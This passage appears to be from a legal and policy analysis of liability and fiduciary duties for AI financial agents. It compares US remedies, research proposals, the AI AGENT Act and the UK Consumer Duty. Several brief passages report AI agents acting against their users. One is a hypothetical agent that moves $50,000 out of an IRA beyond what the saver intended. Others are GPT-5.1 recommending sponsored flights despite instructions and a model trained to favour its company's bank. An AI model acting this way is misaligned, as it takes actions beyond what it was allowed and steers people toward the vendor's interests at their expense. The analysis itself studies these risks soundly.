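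The Advisers Act imposes duties on advisers that most savers could not fully enforce. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), a shareholder in a property investment trust sued the trust's adviser for fraud and breach of fiduciary duty. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that clients can ask a court to cancel an unlawful advisory contract and order the adviser to refund what they paid, less the value of what they received, but cannot sue under the Act for investment losses. If the saver paid an annual fee of 0.25% on $400,000, they could recover at most $1,000 for each year. The SEC can make an adviser compensate clients, as it did with Schwab, but a saver cannot compel the agency to bring a case.

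A saver who opened an IRA on their own normally cannot sue under ERISA, and the tax code's excise tax does not compensate them. They would have to rely mostly on state law.

A saver can recover investment losses through a state-law claim for breach of fiduciary duty. This claim is well suited to a case against a robo-adviser. It is often suited to a case against a broker whose agent chooses the trades, because courts generally hold brokers with discretion to higher duties than brokers that only take orders. A negligence claim against a developer is harder, because many states do not allow one for purely financial losses unless the parties had a special relationship, and the developer will say it had none with the saver.

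Contract claims depend on what the company promised. Consumer software terms often disclaim accuracy and cap damages at roughly what the customer paid over the past year. Under such a cap, a saver who pays $20 a month and loses $58,000 could recover about $240. A specific promise, such as "the agent will never move money out of your IRA", would help the saver much more than general claims about the agent's intelligence or safety. A federal securities fraud claim would require proof that someone at the company acted intentionally or recklessly, and an unexplained model error would rarely prove that.

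Disputes with brokers usually go to FINRA arbitration. Arbitration is usually simpler than a court case, but the losing side has little chance of appeal. Arbitrators can award the full loss, and FINRA's rules bar brokers from using their arbitration clauses to limit the award. Regulation Best Interest does not give customers a separate right to sue, but they can cite a violation as evidence that the broker was careless.

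A developer that is not a FINRA member does not have to join that arbitration, so the saver might have to bring a separate claim against the developer under the developer's own terms. The broker could then blame the model in one case while the developer blamed the broker's data in the other, and the saver would need records from both companies to prove either wrong.

| Arrangement | Likeliest source of recovery | Best claim | Main obstacle |
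|---|---|---|---|
| A. Chat assistant | The deployer | Breach of fiduciary duty or negligence under state law | The saver made the trades |
| B. Robo-adviser | The adviser | Breach of fiduciary duty under state law | Proving that the decision was careless |
| C. Outside agent in an IRA | Uncertain | Negligence against the developer or deployer | Each company denies giving advice, and the evidence is split |
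| C. Agent supplied by the broker | The broker | Breach of duty, in arbitration | The broker calls the trades the customer's own |
| D. Managed account in a 401(k) | The investment manager | ERISA suit | Proving an imprudent process |

### The saver with the least recourse

A saver who lets an outside agent trade unattended in an IRA is in the weakest position. ERISA does not apply, no firm has clearly agreed to be a fiduciary, and the broker can say it followed valid orders. The user of a chat assistant may have equally poor claims but can reject bad advice before acting on it.

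The saver is in a worse position still if they run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own computer, because there is no deployer to sue. The developer may never have dealt with the saver, and its licence will usually disclaim liability. The saver also wrote the instructions and holds the only full record of what the agent did. If the agent sells at the bottom of the market and moves $50,000 out of the account, the saver will probably bear the whole $58,000. They can reduce that risk only in advance, by using a broker that caps the size of an agent's orders or makes the customer confirm each one.

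## Proposals to write fiduciary duties into agents and the law

Researchers and lawmakers have proposed ways to protect savers who would otherwise have little recourse when an agent fails. Some researchers want developers to train or design agents to behave as fiduciaries. Others want Congress to impose fiduciary duties on the companies behind the agents. The SEC's chairman thinks existing principles are enough.

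### Learning the standard from court decisions

*Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) begins with the difficulty of telling an agent what a saver wants. In its example, an agent meant to maximise an imagined client's expected wealth at retirement takes enormous risks, because they raise the average result. The designers then change the goal to the best chance of a comfortable minimum. The next version reaches that minimum only on paper, with investments the client cannot sell without driving down their price. For the third version, the client adds the words "serve as a fiduciary to me".

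Those words help only if the model can interpret them correctly. Nay thinks it could learn to do so from court decisions, because judges apply the standard to situations that contract drafters did not foresee. To test how well models could already interpret the standard, he collected more than 18,000 US opinions from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty, and kept the 1,000 that discussed it most.

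OpenAI's text-davinci-003 model broke each court opinion into steps, each with a situation, an action and the court's view of that action. After filtering, just over 500 opinions remained, with a median of seven steps. Models then had to predict from the situation and the action whether the court's view was positive or negative. Always giving the same answer would have been right about half the time. A small model from 2020 scored 27%, text-davinci-002 scored 73% and text-davinci-003 scored 78%.

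These models are four to six years old, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models know. The answer key is also doubtful, because the model with the best score wrote it and Nay's team of paralegals had not finished checking it. In one published example, about M&T Bank's 401(k), several steps describe what workers alleged, which may not be what the court decided. In one step, the action is that the bank "failed to monitor the Plan's investments". A model could guess from the word "failed" that the court disapproved, without understanding fiduciary duty.

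Nay also suggests using the court's view as a reward in training, so that a model learns to prefer conduct judges have approved. But people rarely sue over good advice, and court records contain few disputes about a single chat that led to a rollover. A model that can predict a ruling may also fail to act on it. In the flight-booking experiment by Wu and colleagues, telling GPT-5.1 to act only for the customer often did not stop it from recommending sponsored flights. Court rulings may be more useful for screening, with a second model holding back any recommendation that resembles conduct courts have condemned.

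### A design procedure in six steps

*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) lists questions for designers and auditors to answer in order. The last column of the table applies them to the saver with $400,000.

| Step | What the designer has to settle | For the saver |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Context | The purpose, roles and rules of the setting | Retirement advice, under ERISA before a rollover and mostly under other laws afterwards |
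| 2. Identification | Whom the system must serve, and who comes first | The saver and perhaps a spouse, but not the vendor's bank |
| 3. Assessment | How to find out those people's best interests | Spending plans, debts, other savings, tolerance for risk |
| 4. Aggregation | How to combine interests that conflict | A couple who disagree about risk |
| 5. Loyalty | Whether the system serves the interests it has assessed | Comparing the vendor's bank with others on equal terms |
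| 6. Care | How much prudence the setting requires | Finding out the old plan's charges first |

Assessment is probably the hardest step. A system can learn from what people do, from what they say they prefer, or from measures of their well-being, and each source can mislead it. Someone may hire an adviser precisely because they handle money badly, so copying their habits would defeat the purpose. Benthall and Shekman illustrate the problem with a standard equation from reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward:

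V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + β × expected V(s′)]

V(s) is the value of the current situation, r(s, a) is the immediate reward from action a, and s′ is the situation that follows. The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. An agent that inferred a yearly β of 0.90 from a saver's spending would value $10,000 in ten years at $3,487 today, or at $7,374 if it inferred a β of 0.97.

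Benthall and Shekman suggest that an agent could keep the saver's own goals but assume more patience than the saver shows. Many people want this from an adviser. But a vendor that charges a percentage of the account earns more when savers leave their money invested, so it has a conflict of interest in choosing how much patience to assume (β).

The law can sometimes settle in advance what beneficiaries want. The prudent investor rule, for example, treats a trust's beneficiaries as wanting the best return for a given risk. This gives the agent's designer a clear target, but that target would not account for a saver who needs $40,000 a year until a pension starts.

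To make an agent loyal, its designer combines a general rule against conflicts of interest with specific duties such as disclosure. The specific duties matter because an objective that leaves out something the saver values can produce arbitrarily bad results. The duty of care includes checking the assumptions a model uses when it has little information, such as a typical 401(k) fee when it can't find the real one.

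Benthall and Shekman warn that following the procedure may be necessary for compliance but is never sufficient. Two designers could answer all of its questions conscientiously and still build very different agents.

### Products that present themselves as advisers

Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that people will rely on a conversational agent as they would on a human adviser if a company designs it to seem attentive, understanding and competent to advise. Erickson therefore proposes that the company owe them comparable duties to serve their best interests, deal with conflicts of interest and protect their privacy.

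Under this approach, an agent might state a conflict at the top of its message. If the conflict were harmful enough, the agent could decline to answer and explain why. Under Erickson's test, an agent should disclose a conflict if a reasonable person would consider the agent compromised by its ownership, finances or political incentives. A vendor that owned the recommended bank would clearly have to disclose its ownership.

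The paper is a short argument with no experiment or draft law, but its trigger for the duty could cover a chat assistant that answers one question about a rollover. The five-part test does not cover such an assistant. The proposal's weakness is that a vendor might escape the duty by making its agent sound colder without changing its recommendations.

### Four obligations for developers and deployers

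In August 2026, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI published a brief on conflicts of interest. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, argue that the companies, not the software, should bear a duty of loyalty. They doubt that common law would impose one, because an agency relationship requires the principal to exercise direct control over the agent. They therefore want a statute or regulation with at least four obligations:

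1. **Disclosure.** Companies would reveal commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees and shared revenue.
2. **No harmful steering.** Agents could not steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
3. **Limits on data.** Companies would use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions. Advertising, model training and other uses would require informed consent.
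4. **Consent for high-stakes actions.** In areas such as finance, the agent would need the user's approval before certain actions that are hard to reverse.

The second obligation goes further than disclosure, which the brief considers inadequate because users can't see the options an agent rejected. A vendor might still argue that the $2,400 a year it makes on the saver's cash is not material because it is 0.6% of the account.

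Genasci Smith and colleagues would apply the duty only to what an agent does within the authority its user has delegated. They take this limit from ERISA, under which a firm is a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions. The duty would cover an agent that executed the rollover but probably not a chat assistant that only recommended it, so the $400,000 decision could fall outside the duty if the saver filled in the forms.

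Because users rarely notice steering and each loss is usually small, the brief would supplement lawsuits by having companies tell the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, about unauthorised actions and financial damage. Digital credentials would let a broker check what a saver had authorised an agent to do. The broker could then accept the agent's trades but refuse its request to move $50,000 out of an IRA.

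### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a draft bill on consumer agents on 29 June 2026. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* describes it as a consumer protection measure for online commerce. The bill would require large platforms to give users' agents access, and companies offering those agents to register with the FTC.

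Section 3(g) of the June text of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) sets out the duties. An agent could not manage a user's financial accounts in a way that benefited itself at the user's expense, caused reasonably foreseeable harm, or went against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It would have to act with the care of an "ordinarily prudent person", keep real-time records, and not use personal data for advertising. No contract, terms of service or consent could waive these duties, which is stricter than the Advisers Act, under which a client can generally consent to a conflict.

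The draft fits retirement savings badly in several places:

- **Coverage.** The duties apply to agents that users authorise to deal with a platform with more than 50 million US customers. Robinhood has about 28 million. An agent that also worked on a larger platform might owe the duties when it traded at Robinhood, but the wording leaves this open.
- **Self-dealing.** The ban covers conduct that benefits the agent, and software cannot benefit from anything. A court would probably read this as including the company that provides the agent, but its affiliated bank is a harder case.
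- **Harm.** Falling share prices are a foreseeable harm, so a literal reading could forbid ordinary investing.
- **Responsibility.** A provider must take reasonable measures to make its agents comply, but an agent's violations are attributable to it only if they form a pattern or practice. One bad rollover might not count.
- **Savers who run their own agents.** The definition of a provider includes a user who operates an agent for themselves. A saver running an open-weight model would therefore be the company responsible for protecting them.

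The bill would let independent bodies certify agents, and certification would create a presumption that the agent complied. A certifier could earn up to half its revenue from a single provider, whereas ERISA's exemption for computer models limits the certifying expert to 10%. The FTC would write the rules with three banking and consumer finance regulators. The SEC would join only a working group on fraud and mistakes, and the Labor Department has no named role.

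Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). According to an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the introduced version keeps the non-waivable duties but has no rule for dividing losses among users, platforms and providers when an agent exceeds its authority. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

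### The case for existing law

Atkins takes the opposing view in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (May 2026). He calls it "understandable but erroneous" to think that AI requires an entirely new regulatory regime. He compares AI to earlier tools, from the telegraph to electronic trading, that each seemed at the time to demand new safeguards. He accepts that opaque models make decisions harder to understand and that errors could spread quickly, but maintains that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy".

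This position has advantages. Rules about a particular kind of model would soon be out of date. A rule written for chatbots in 2023, for example, might well not have covered agents that place trades. The Advisers Act's duties already apply to a registered adviser whatever software it uses. Atkins also cites the SEC's experience with electronic trading systems in the 1990s, when the agency let them develop under individual letters before writing rules to fit them.

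But his principle helps only if it is clear which firm is responsible, and for outside agents that is unsettled. In the same speech, Atkins proposed considering new rules on how the definitions of "exchange", "broker" and "dealer" apply to blockchain trading software, because it does not fit neatly into existing categories. He proposed nothing comparable for outside agents, although they don't fit neatly either.

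The SEC held a roundtable on AI on 9 November. Alois (2026) reports in *SEC And AI* that the panels were to discuss how market participants use AI and machine-understandable data, the risks and costs, and how the SEC could support their use. Chairman Atkins gave the closing remarks, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Chairman Atkins Delivers Closing Remarks at Roundtable on Machine-Understandable Data* (2026). The SEC does not appear to have announced any decision on agents' fiduciary duties since then.

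Many in the industry also want flexibility, though not necessarily the status quo. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of federal regulators, held its own AI roundtable in March. According to FSOC (2026), many participants asked for rules based on principles and outcomes, and some wanted regulators to update their expectations about human review of agents.

### Judging firms by customers' outcomes

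The United Kingdom already has a rule of roughly that kind. Since July 2023, the Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty has required firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial goals. The rules cover product design, value for money, customer understanding and customer support. Firms must also monitor the results their customers get.

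The Consumer Duty does not make a firm a fiduciary or guarantee investment returns. A firm is not at fault merely because a customer loses money on a risk they understood and accepted. But disclosure alone does not satisfy the duty if a product offers poor value.

The regulator applied this to cash in December 2023, when it told investment platforms and personal pension providers to make sure the interest they kept on customers' cash was consistent with fair value, and to stop keeping interest while charging a fee on the same cash. In the United States, the SEC treated Ally's violation as ending once the firm disclosed its conflict. A British firm with the vendor's arrangement would have to justify paying 2 percentage points less than a money market fund.

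An outcome standard suits opaque software because a regulator can compare what different groups of savers received without knowing how the model chose. The standard is harder to apply to retirement savings, since the most important outcome may be decades away. Regulators would have to rely on early signs such as fees, cash levels and taxes on withdrawals.

Customers can't sue for a breach of the Consumer Duty itself, but they can complain for free to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order a firm to pay compensation. The duty generally covers only firms that the regulator authorises, so a developer without authorisation could avoid it in the UK, much as it could avoid fiduciary duties in the US.

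### The same saver under each approach

| Approach | The $120,000 at the vendor's bank | The rollover recommendation | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on court decisions | The agent may recognise self-dealing | It may learn to ask about fees | Gives the saver no claim if it fails |
| Six-step design procedure | The bank's profit stays out of the agent's objective | The designer decides which facts it must obtain | Voluntary |
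| Duties for products that act like advisers | The agent discloses the conflict or declines to advise | Covers even a single question | No legal text |
| Stanford's four obligations | Disclosure, and no materially harmful steering | Approval before the transfer, but advice alone is probably outside | Needs legislation or regulation |
| AI AGENT Act, June draft | Consent could not excuse self-dealing | Ordinary prudence | Covers few brokers; no rule on losses |
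| Existing US law | Disclosure may be enough if the vendor is an adviser | A duty of care if the vendor is an adviser | Developers that deny being advisers |
| UK Consumer Duty | The vendor must show fair value | The vendor must avoid foreseeable harm | Generally limited to authorised firms |

### Objections to fiduciary AI

Some legal scholars, including Lionel Smith in *The Motive, Not the Deed* (2003), argue that a fiduciary's loyalty depends on their reasons for acting. On that view, software that has no reasons of its own cannot be loyal, however good its recommendations are.

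The usual reply to the objection that software cannot be loyal is that it doesn't need to be. Erickson, like Genasci Smith and colleagues, puts the duty on companies, whose staff have motives and whose records a court can examine. In *Capital Gains*, the Supreme Court also allowed the SEC to act on an undisclosed conflict without proving intent. This answers the objection for most purposes, but it works less well when a company sincerely wants to serve savers and its model has learned in training to favor the company's bank. In that case, the better complaint may be that the company breached its duty of care by failing to test the model.

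Another worry is that "best interest" is too vague to train on. A developer needs examples it can score, but two good advisers may disagree about the right answer. Nay replies that vagueness lets a standard cover situations nobody foresaw, and that rules are less precise than they look. He cites an experiment in which 52 programmers independently wrote code to enforce simple speed limits. When run on the same driving data, their programs issued significantly different numbers and types of tickets.

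A sensible compromise is to train and test agents on specific duties, such as asking what the old plan charges, and keep the broad standard for judging conduct afterwards. Benthall and Shekman describe a similar division. This compromise doesn't settle what an agent should do when a saver's instructions conflict with the saver's interests. If prices fall and the saver demands that the agent sell everything, an obedient agent would sell and a more protective one might refuse. Erickson favours an adviser that warns people but respects their autonomy. Under the June draft of the AI AGENT Act, the agent might break one duty by selling and another by refusing.

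In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen questioned proposals that companies such as Facebook should owe fiduciary duties to their users. Directors of a Delaware company must serve its shareholders, and conduct that may harm users is profitable for a business that relies on targeted advertising. Khan and Pozen doubted that such a company could be loyal to both shareholders and users, and worried that a weak duty would distract lawmakers from deeper reforms.

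Benthall and Shekman answer that directors must obey the law, and that penalties for betraying users would hurt shareholders too. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that healthcare and finance companies already balance these duties. Both points hold if the penalty is larger than the profit, but the initial excise tax on a prohibited transaction may be much smaller. Changing how companies earn money may do more than threatening them with penalties. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the AI AGENT Act's duties to push providers towards subscriptions and flat fees.

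Heavier duties could also leave people with small accounts without advice. An adviser that charges 0.25% earns $1,000 a year on $400,000 but $14 on $5,600, the average balance in Robinhood's automated service in April 2026. If compliance cost $20 a year per customer, the adviser would lose money on the smaller account.

The evidence from human advisers is mixed. Britain banned commissions on most retail investment advice at the end of 2012. In the regulator's 2024 survey, only about 9% of adults had received regulated advice in the previous year, though the ban is not the only reason. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2019) compared annuity sales in US states with different fiduciary rules for brokers and found that a fiduciary duty raised risk-adjusted returns by about 0.25 percentage points.

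For software, testing and certification are mostly fixed costs, so the cost per customer depends largely on how many customers a vendor has. If these costs came to $1 million a year, a vendor with 300,000 customers would pay about $3.33 per customer, and one with 5,000 would pay $200. Strict duties may therefore harm small vendors more than small savers, although savers could still suffer if only a few large companies remained.

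Regulators can also adjust the duty to suit the decision. Since April 2026, British firms have been able to offer "targeted support", in which they suggest a course of action to a group of customers in similar circumstances without giving each one full individual advice. A comparable US rule could let an agent suggest a target-date fund to a 25-year-old with $4,000, but require a full inquiry before it recommends moving $400,000 out of a 401(k).
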